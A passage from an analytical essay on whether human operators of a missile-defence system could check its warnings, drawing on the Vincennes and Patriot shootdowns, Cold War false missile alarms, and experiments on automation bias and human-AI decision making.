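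A call to headquarters might have helped, since other units could have known that British aircraft were returning. But vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating without its usual connection to other units. According to another FlightGlobal article, the operators were newly trained and destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres.

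The British inquiry found causes beyond the crew's actions. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft while following its rules for self-defence, and that several other factors had contributed. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists these factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the crew's training, autonomous operation, the Tornado's transponder and the routing of aircraft. The crew had obeyed the rules, which suggests that the rules required very little checking.

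According to The Cove, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the computer classified it. Even allowing for the interceptor's flight time, the crew had several times as long as the 28 seconds in the SDI timeline. But the extra time was of little use because they had no way to check the classification. They had only a display, no reply from the Tornado's transponder, and no working connection to anyone with better information.

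The crew had some room for independent judgment. Someone who knew Iraq's weapons and the routes of returning aircraft well might have doubted the symbol, as Carlson doubted the F-14. That would have taken more experience than the crew had, and considerable nerve, because if they had held fire and the missile had been real, it would have hit their own radar.

A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the same war. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). An incident database that reprints the article classes the event as a misclassification by the system followed by a human's approval to fire, which puts it in the same broad group as the Tornado. The operators may have approved the wrong classification because they had no means of checking it or because they did not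 use the means they had. They would be captive only if they had no means of checking.

### Who was captive to the computer?

The table sorts the cases by what failed. The Vincennes appears twice because its two false reports had different causes. The table also includes Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the commander in Bahrain who approved Rogers's plan to fire.

| Case | Machine's output | What failed | Captive to the computer? |
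|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, altitude | Right | The crew misread or misreported it, and nobody checked | No |
| Vincennes, transponder code | A real code, probably from another aircraft; the main computer was right | An operator matched the code to the wrong aircraft | Only slightly: the equipment was misleading, but a check was available |
| Less in Bahrain | None reached him directly | He had no information except the ship's report | No, but captive to the crew |
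| Tornado | Wrong | The crew accepted it and had little other information | Largely |
| F/A-18 | Wrong | Somebody approved the launch | Possibly |

The accident that prompted Zimmerman's article is therefore poor evidence for his claim, while the Tornado shooting is good evidence for it. The three shootings show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often operators are captive. Inquiries follow disasters, and a crew that correctly ignores a false classification may never appear in a public report.

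The two cases also suggest different remedies. A clearer display of altitude could have helped Rogers, because the correct figure was already available to his crew. It would not have helped the Patriot crew, whose display was clear but wrong. They needed a link to other units, and a more prominent missile symbol might even have made matters worse.

Less's position was the most like a strategic-defence commander's, because he was far from the event and had to answer quickly. The equipment that should have shown him the ships' shared data was not working, and the US Department of Defense report concludes that he could not have verified what the Vincennes told him. He agreed to the plan within about a minute, on condition that Rogers warn the aircraft first. The condition was prudent, but it did not test whether the aircraft was an F-14, because an F-14 on an attack run would probably have ignored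 the warning, as the airliner did.

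## How did people recognise false warnings of missile attack?

Officers who watched for nuclear missiles usually had some way to check their computers, whereas Rear Admiral Less could not check the reports he received from the Vincennes. In 1979 and 1980, faults at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) put imaginary Soviet missiles on American screens. Officers compared the screens with data from satellites and radars that did not pass through the faulty equipment. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only satellite data, and doubted it because it showed just five missiles. In 1995 Russian officers tracked an unexpected Norwegian rocket until its course showed that it was harmless. None of these officers simply accepted what their computers showed, but most of them needed minutes to judge it, and a boost-phase defence would have to fire within seconds.

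### How the United States checks a warning

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines shortly after launch, and that ground radars later detect the missile itself. Confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a burning engine to an infrared telescope, but it does not return a radar echo. If a radar picks up a falling piece of space debris, no satellite will have detected a launch a few minutes earlier.

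Radar confirmation comes late because the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile from the Soviet Union, and the northern radars gave about 15. The flight takes about half an hour, so officers would have had to wait roughly 15 minutes after launch for radar confirmation. A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes in total, though coastal radars could detect it within minutes of launch.

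Officers could also recognise some false warnings because data reached them by more than one route. The satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. Comparing them could reveal an error in NORAD's computers, but not one in a sensor.

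If anything looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts conferred by telephone. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate the data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

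In a false alarm on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the warning and described it to Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom could have put the President on the line at once, but only with "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

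### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning display. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, more than 200 of them from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The scenario was designed to imitate a mass attack, and NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the display was false. If the submarine missiles had been real, the first might have landed within a few minutes.

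In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and that the radars were working but showed none of the 200 submarine missiles. This could not have been true in a real attack. According to Brown, officers conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first display to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way, so the two figures may refer to different steps.

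Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, without the President on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes. This contradicts Brown's memo, in which he told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

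Staff could resolve such a case even faster when they knew that a test was in progress. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data entered the warning system as real data on 5 and 6 March 1980. A general was monitoring both tests from NORAD, and the organisers had told all the users about the second one beforehand. Staff recognised both errors immediately.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

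At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later they showed many more. The display cleared, then showed missiles from the Soviet Union. Some time later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

All of these reports came from NORAD. To check that the line was open, NORAD continually sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages, not in the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so they could not see the false missile counts that the other posts were receiving.

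Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, partly because the sensors had detected nothing. A White House fact sheet, which Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department two days later, also stresses that the sensors connected directly to the command posts gave no sign of attack. The officers had other reasons that did not depend on sensors, since the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce and different posts saw different numbers. To notice this, people needed only to know roughly what an attack should look like and to be able to telephone each other.

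The alert continued after they had worked this out. According to NORAD's timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first threatening display. About two minutes after that display, SAC had sounded the klaxon that sent bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to do so on any indication of an attack. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and SAC sent the crews to their bombers again. SAC then changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

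Hart and Goldwater said the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had correctly evaluated the machine's error. But GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two assessments are compatible, because no one was about to launch a nuclear missile, but SAC had a rule to act first and check afterwards.

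The best-known story about these alarms is less reliable than the official reports. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, published it in 1996 after hearing it from Brzezinski. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the President when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had detected a launch.

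The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and Odom did monitor a conference call on the night of 3 June. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm, so somebody probably misremembered the two events as one.

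### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States. Reports of four more followed. Relations with Washington were already very poor, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

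Petrov had no second sensor to consult, because real missiles would not come within range of Soviet radar for many minutes. But he knew the satellite system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He also expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five made no sense to him.

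Petrov reported a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) write in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that he decided less than five minutes after the warning and was largely guessing. His superiors could have overruled him, because the system had already sent the warning to the general staff automatically. The radars later detected nothing, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. This showed that he had been right, but it came too late to explain his decision.

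RFE/RL reports that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had triggered the satellite's false alarm, and that a program that should have filtered it out had failed. In the American false alarms, NORAD's sensors had worked correctly, and the false missiles had arisen in the computers and communications behind them. The Soviet sensor had responded to a real flash of light, so a direct line from the satellite to Petrov's desk would have carried the same misleading signal.

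We know Petrov's reasons mainly from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. In the Sun Journal he recalled legs "of cotton" and a stupor before his sense of duty took over, which does not sound like calm deduction. He may have worked out some of his reasons afterwards. The popular claim that he saved the world is also overstated, because it assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles on a satellite warning alone. They had organised their forces mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate.

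### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar operators, who saw a single object climbing fast, much as a Trident missile from an American submarine would. A Trident launched from those waters might have left the Russians about ten minutes to respond.

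The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The officers kept tracking the rocket with the same sensor, without consulting a different kind, and after several minutes its course showed that it was not heading for Russia. Russian satellites could not have helped much, because they mainly monitored the silo fields in the United States and not the northern seas.

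The radar was also right in a sense, since there was a rocket. Norway's notice could have settled the matter at once, as advance notice of the tests did at NORAD in March 1980. Russia does not seem to have published an inquiry, and much of the story depends on Yeltsin's remark and later interviews, so it is hard to judge how alarmed the Russian leaders were.

### Would these checks work in the boost phase?

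A boost-phase defence would have to release its interceptors about a minute after launch. The table shows which checks could have helped that early. It includes an alarm in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands for training. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo in the National Security Archive records that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

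| Event | Source of the error | What settled it | Available about a minute after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time passed | No |
| November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's computers | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Satellites yes, radars no |
| March 1980, Soviet training launch | Real missile, uncertain course | Impact in Kamchatka | No |
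| June 1980 | Chip in NORAD's message equipment | Sensors detected nothing, and displays disagreed | Satellites and displays yes, radars no |
| September 1983 | Sunlight fooled a satellite | Too few missiles, then nothing on radar | Number of missiles perhaps, radar no |
| January 1995 | Real rocket, mistaken for a missile | Its course | No |

A boost-phase defence could not use dual phenomenology in its usual form, because ground radars would confirm a Soviet launch about 15 minutes after it happened and even a slow booster burns out within five. Waiting to see where the object goes would not work either, because by then an interceptor could no longer reach the booster.

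Comparing the computer's report with the satellites' own data looks more promising, because it can take seconds. It would have exposed the American computer faults of 1979 and 1980, but the officers in November 1979 took up to a minute to notice the discrepancy. If the SDI commander had needed a full minute, the answer would have come about half a minute after the planned release. A commander with some training and both displays side by side might have been quicker.

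This comparison does not help when the satellites themselves are wrong, as they were in 1983. The commander would see two displays that agreed and might become more confident in a mistake. As the earlier calculation of odds showed, confirmation from a second source adds almost no evidence of an attack if that source shares the first one's fault.

Judging whether an attack is plausible needs no extra equipment and little time, but it depends on guessing the enemy's plan correctly. Petrov thought five missiles were too few to be an attack. In 1995 one missile was enough to cause alarm, because a single nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars before a larger strike. If an operator reasoned as Petrov did while running a missile shield meant to stop an accidental launch or a small attack from North Korea, they would refuse to fire in the cases the shield was built for.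 His reasoning also would not have caught the November 1979 error, because the test scenario contained a convincing number of missiles.

The US Strategic Command's 2011 rules, which it may since have replaced, treat short warnings differently from long ones (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). For attacks on North America, the rules require unambiguous warning and rely on both infrared and radar. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, they put speed first and accept more false reports, because the missiles arrive so soon. Troops lose little if they take cover after a false warning. A boost-phase defence would have even less time than those troops, but a mistake could lead to a confrontation with another nuclear power.

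The closest precedent for releasing interceptors is probably SAC's order to start the bombers' engines, not the command posts' judgment that the warning was false. SAC had to act early because bombers that waited might never take off. Its duty officer acted on the display within two minutes, and did so again three days later. The order did little damage because crews could switch the engines off, but a commander who released interceptors on the same evidence could not return them to their satellites.

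Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding to it. The officials they consulted agreed that each job would be hard enough under such pressure. The SDI organisation's 1988 plan gave both jobs to the commander of strategic defence, who would have had 28 seconds to do both.

### A record of correct refusals

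The Americans' record of recognising false warnings appears impressive. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Staff who assess that many odd signals become good at recognising the usual causes, such as a test, a natural source of heat or a Soviet training launch.

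But the record was bound to look reassuring, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The seven alarms that Brzezinski counted and the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 also give only eleven cases, all of which officers judged correctly. Even if those were a random sample, eleven successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 24 per cent. They were not a random sample of crises, however. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the same false alarms had come during serious tension with Moscow.

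The record also contains no real attacks, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. The cases therefore show that people can disbelieve a machine, but not that they can tell when it is right. Petrov's disbelief also carried a fairly low risk, because if he had been wrong, Soviet radars would have found the missiles several minutes later and his superiors would still have had some time to respond. A boost-phase operator who wrongly dismissed a warning would have lost the chance to stop the missiles before they released their warheads.

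Controllers were good at recognising false data during the June 1980 alarms, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An enemy might send such data deliberately, and officers who had just dismissed warnings of two hundred missiles would then have to recognise that the next warnings were real.

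## What do experiments show about people who decide with computer advice?

In experiments, people often follow a computer's wrong advice even when they could have checked it. The rate ranges from less than a tenth of the time to nearly always, and seems to depend on who the people are and whether they form their own view before seeing the computer's. Researchers can't measure such rates from real accidents and false alarms, because they can't rerun those events with the computer switched off.

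Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or alerts without weighing other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as an operator would by approving fire in response to a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a real launch that the computers had classified as sunlit cloud. People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

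### A simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing the same simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, they had to press the right button. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were.

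The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. The students who had it missed 41 per cent of those six, while the students without it missed only 3 per cent. On six other occasions the aid gave the students an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and they followed it 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

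The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. The aid would look like a success to a designer who saw only the total score, which rose from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89 because the aid's help on ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused.

These results give a rough idea of how much a human approval is worth as evidence. Its weight is the chance that the person approves when the machine is right, divided by the chance that the person approves when it is wrong. The students responded correctly to 94 per cent of the aid's correct prompts and followed 65 per cent of its wrong ones, so the weight is

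0.94 / 0.65 ≈ 1.4

In the earlier example of an alarm on a quiet day, the alarm alone meant a 9 per cent chance of attack, and an independent sensor's confirmation raised this to 91 per cent. Approval from an operator who behaved like these students would raise the chance from 9 per cent to only about 12.5 per cent. A refusal would be more informative, lowering it to about 1.6 per cent. Approval from an operator who approves everything would leave it at 9 per cent.

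### Failing to look

The students in the simulator might have ignored the instruments, or looked at them and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that showed people both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying an airliner whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had mostly not looked at the instruments. But the scenarios lacked the simulator's workload, so busy people might still discount what they see.

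In other scenarios, people preferred acting to doing nothing. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor while one source called for an emergency shutdown and the other reported that all was well. They tended to follow whichever source called for the shutdown, even if it was the less reliable one, and the tendency was stronger when failing to act might release radioactivity. A missile-defence operator faces a similar choice. The students' preference may have been rational, because a small chance of a disaster can justify a costly precaution, but the same reasoning would lead an operator to act on many false alarms.

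In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. Training students about these errors reduced errors of commission.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, yet they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in simulated flights were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as sailors on the Vincennes misremembered the airliner's altitude. An operator's later account of having checked is therefore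 weak evidence that they did.

### Cadets, soldiers and the general public

An experiment with future officers found much lower rates. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets had to compare features such as the shape of the tail, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, about as long as an SDI commander might have had to think. After answering, they usually received advice, which the experimenters attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

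The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who did the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. On the easier pictures, which were clear enough for people to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. Military training may explain the gap, but the groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart.

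The order of events probably explains much of the difference between the cadets' 8 per cent and the 65 per cent in the simulated cockpit. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so following the advice meant changing their minds. The students in the cockpit received the advice first, while busy with something else. A missile-defence commander would be in the students' position, because the commander would first learn of a possible attack from the computer's warning.

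Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure looks too high, because only about half of the trials included correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figure seems to include many people whose first answer was already correct.

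The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when they described it as still undergoing tests. It made little difference whether the adviser was presented as a machine or a human. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser as well calibrated. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the advice was right half the time under either description. An operator who has to rely on a certificate of testing likewise cannot tell from it whether the machine is right about the event in hand.

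The 2022 survey covered about 9,000 adults, some 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. The rate was probably much higher when the advice contradicted their first answer, because random advice would have agreed with it about half the time.

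Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with experience. The researchers scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. Those with the lowest scores switched to the AI's answer about 20 per cent of the time. The estimated rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. This is plausible, but the upper end of the curve rests on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching was also not necessarily a mistake, because the average respondent had identified only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice.

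The largest recent experiment with military personnel, "Black Box Warfare", tested 2,015 Israeli participants on a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Participants showed aversion instead of bias. They were reluctant to rely on the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage, though explanations of its advice made them less reluctant. A commenter on Schneier's page contrasted this with reports that Israeli operators had approved a real system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on that system was probably wrong about how little time operators had. Even so, people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would in a long campaign.

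The Israeli result may not apply to missile defence. A strike on a building can kill bystanders whom the operator can picture, whereas an interceptor is aimed at an unmanned missile, and any harm from a mistake would come later, through another government's reaction. An operator might therefore feel less reluctant than the Israeli soldiers did.

### Hurry, high stakes and language models

Time pressure seems to increase reliance on a machine, though the effect is not large or consistent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed medical tissue samples with AI advice. Their average shift towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI advice more readily when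 they had more time. People can use extra time to find fault with the advice or to become persuaded by it.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more to lose were no better at rejecting wrong advice from an AI. They took longer over their decisions, yet tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, but it counts against the hope that high stakes alone will make an operator judge independently.

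Experiments on current language models come mostly from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which reports a trial under real clinical conditions, found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could barely distinguish notes written by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes written by those who did not. This trial is reassuring about ordinary consultations, but it did not measure what doctors do when the chatbot is badly wrong.

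An operator who cannot tell whether an alarm is real should be able to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. If operators react the same way, a recommendation to fire could make them less willing to admit that they can't tell, even if they have no better grounds for a decision.

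### Does adding a person improve on the machine?

In most experiments, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

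A g of 0 means no difference, and a negative g means that the combination did worse. Compared with the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, the combinations had an average g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is by convention a small loss. Compared with humans alone, the combinations did considerably better, with a g of 0.64. People usually did better with the AI's help, but the combination usually did not beat the better of the two working alone.

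The average conceals a large difference between two situations. When the human was better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
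| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

It seems that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule it in the wrong cases. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as an operator does when approving or refusing to fire. When people created something, such as a text or picture, any gain from the combination was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On average, neither explaining the AI's advice nor stating its confidence made a significant difference.

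Whether requiring a human decision would improve a missile defence therefore depends partly on whether people or computers are better at recognising an attack, and nobody has the data to settle that. Computers may well be better at other parts of the job. In a US Air Force exercise, people took about 19 minutes to draw up plans of action, and 48 per cent of the plans were viable. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account of the same series of tests. An operator could reasonably let such a system match interceptors to boosters, but its skill at planning would not show that it can tell a missile attack from sunlight on a cloud.

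Congress might also require a person because it would accept a slightly less effective shield in exchange for fewer catastrophic mistakes. Most of these experiments don't measure that tradeoff, because they count every error equally.

### Bias, deference or nothing else to go on

A person who agrees with a machine may be biased, may be deferring rationally because the machine is more accurate, or may have no other evidence. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is correct from a high rate of agreement or a high rate of following wrong advice.

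Suppose a machine answers questions with two possible answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, a person does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when the machine is right and the person wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07), so the machine is right in 0.27 / 0.34, or 79 per cent, of their disagreements. If the person cannot tell when the machine is wrong, they do best by always following it. They would then follow all of its wrong advice without being biased.

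People who lack other evidence may also follow a machine's advice, even with no particular reason to think the machine is good. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 per cent did after learning that an AI had chosen C. Participants who copied the AI said they trusted it not to make mistakes, but they also had little other evidence. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a wrong symbol on the display and had no working link to better information.

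An experimenter can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is bias | If it is rational deference | If it is lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a second source that is plainly better than the machine | People still follow much of the wrong advice | They switch to the better source | They switch to the better source |
| Make the machine less accurate than the person, and tell the person so | They still follow it too often | They stop following it | Does not apply, because the person has evidence |
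| Take the advice away | They do better on the cases where it was wrong | They do worse overall | They are reduced to guessing |

The simulated cockpit experiment comes closest to isolating bias. The students knew their instruments were perfect, and a comparison group showed what people did without the aid. Even so, a student might have decided that checking every prompt was not worth the effort. Recording where people look and making checks effortless would help to test this possibility.

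The aircraft-identification experiments provide weaker evidence on this point. The researchers concentrated on the easier pictures to separate wrong advice that people might have detected from advice that nobody could check. But they told people that some advisers were well tested when the advice was no better than chance, so following it may have been a reasonable response to misleading information.

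Comparing a machine's advice with identical advice from a human shows whether people respond differently to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. The cadets were open to advice in general, whether it came from a robot or a human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether they were wrong to follow the advice.

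*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Zimmerman's captive operator fails to meet this standard, however alert and sceptical, because the operator lacks the evidence to judge the advice. If Zimmerman is right about what the operator can see, eliminating automation bias would not solve this problem.

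### From volunteers to missile crews

None of these experiments tested a missile-defence crew. The participants were students earning course credit and members of the public answering a survey. They had minutes of practice, whereas a crew would have months or years, and they had no orders to follow. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than they should, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not the operator's psychology. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who would be a closer match for a strategic commander, but it measured their trust in AI, not whether they would catch its errors.

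Expertise probably reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. All of them had the image in front of them. A missile-defence operator might have less evidence to examine, and checking is harder in missile defence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as a machine's output becomes harder to verify.

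Long practice with a machine may even make a person's judgment less independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A crew that learned what an attack looks like from the defence system's displays could pick up the system's mistakes in the same way, and would then agree with it sincerely but for the wrong reasons.

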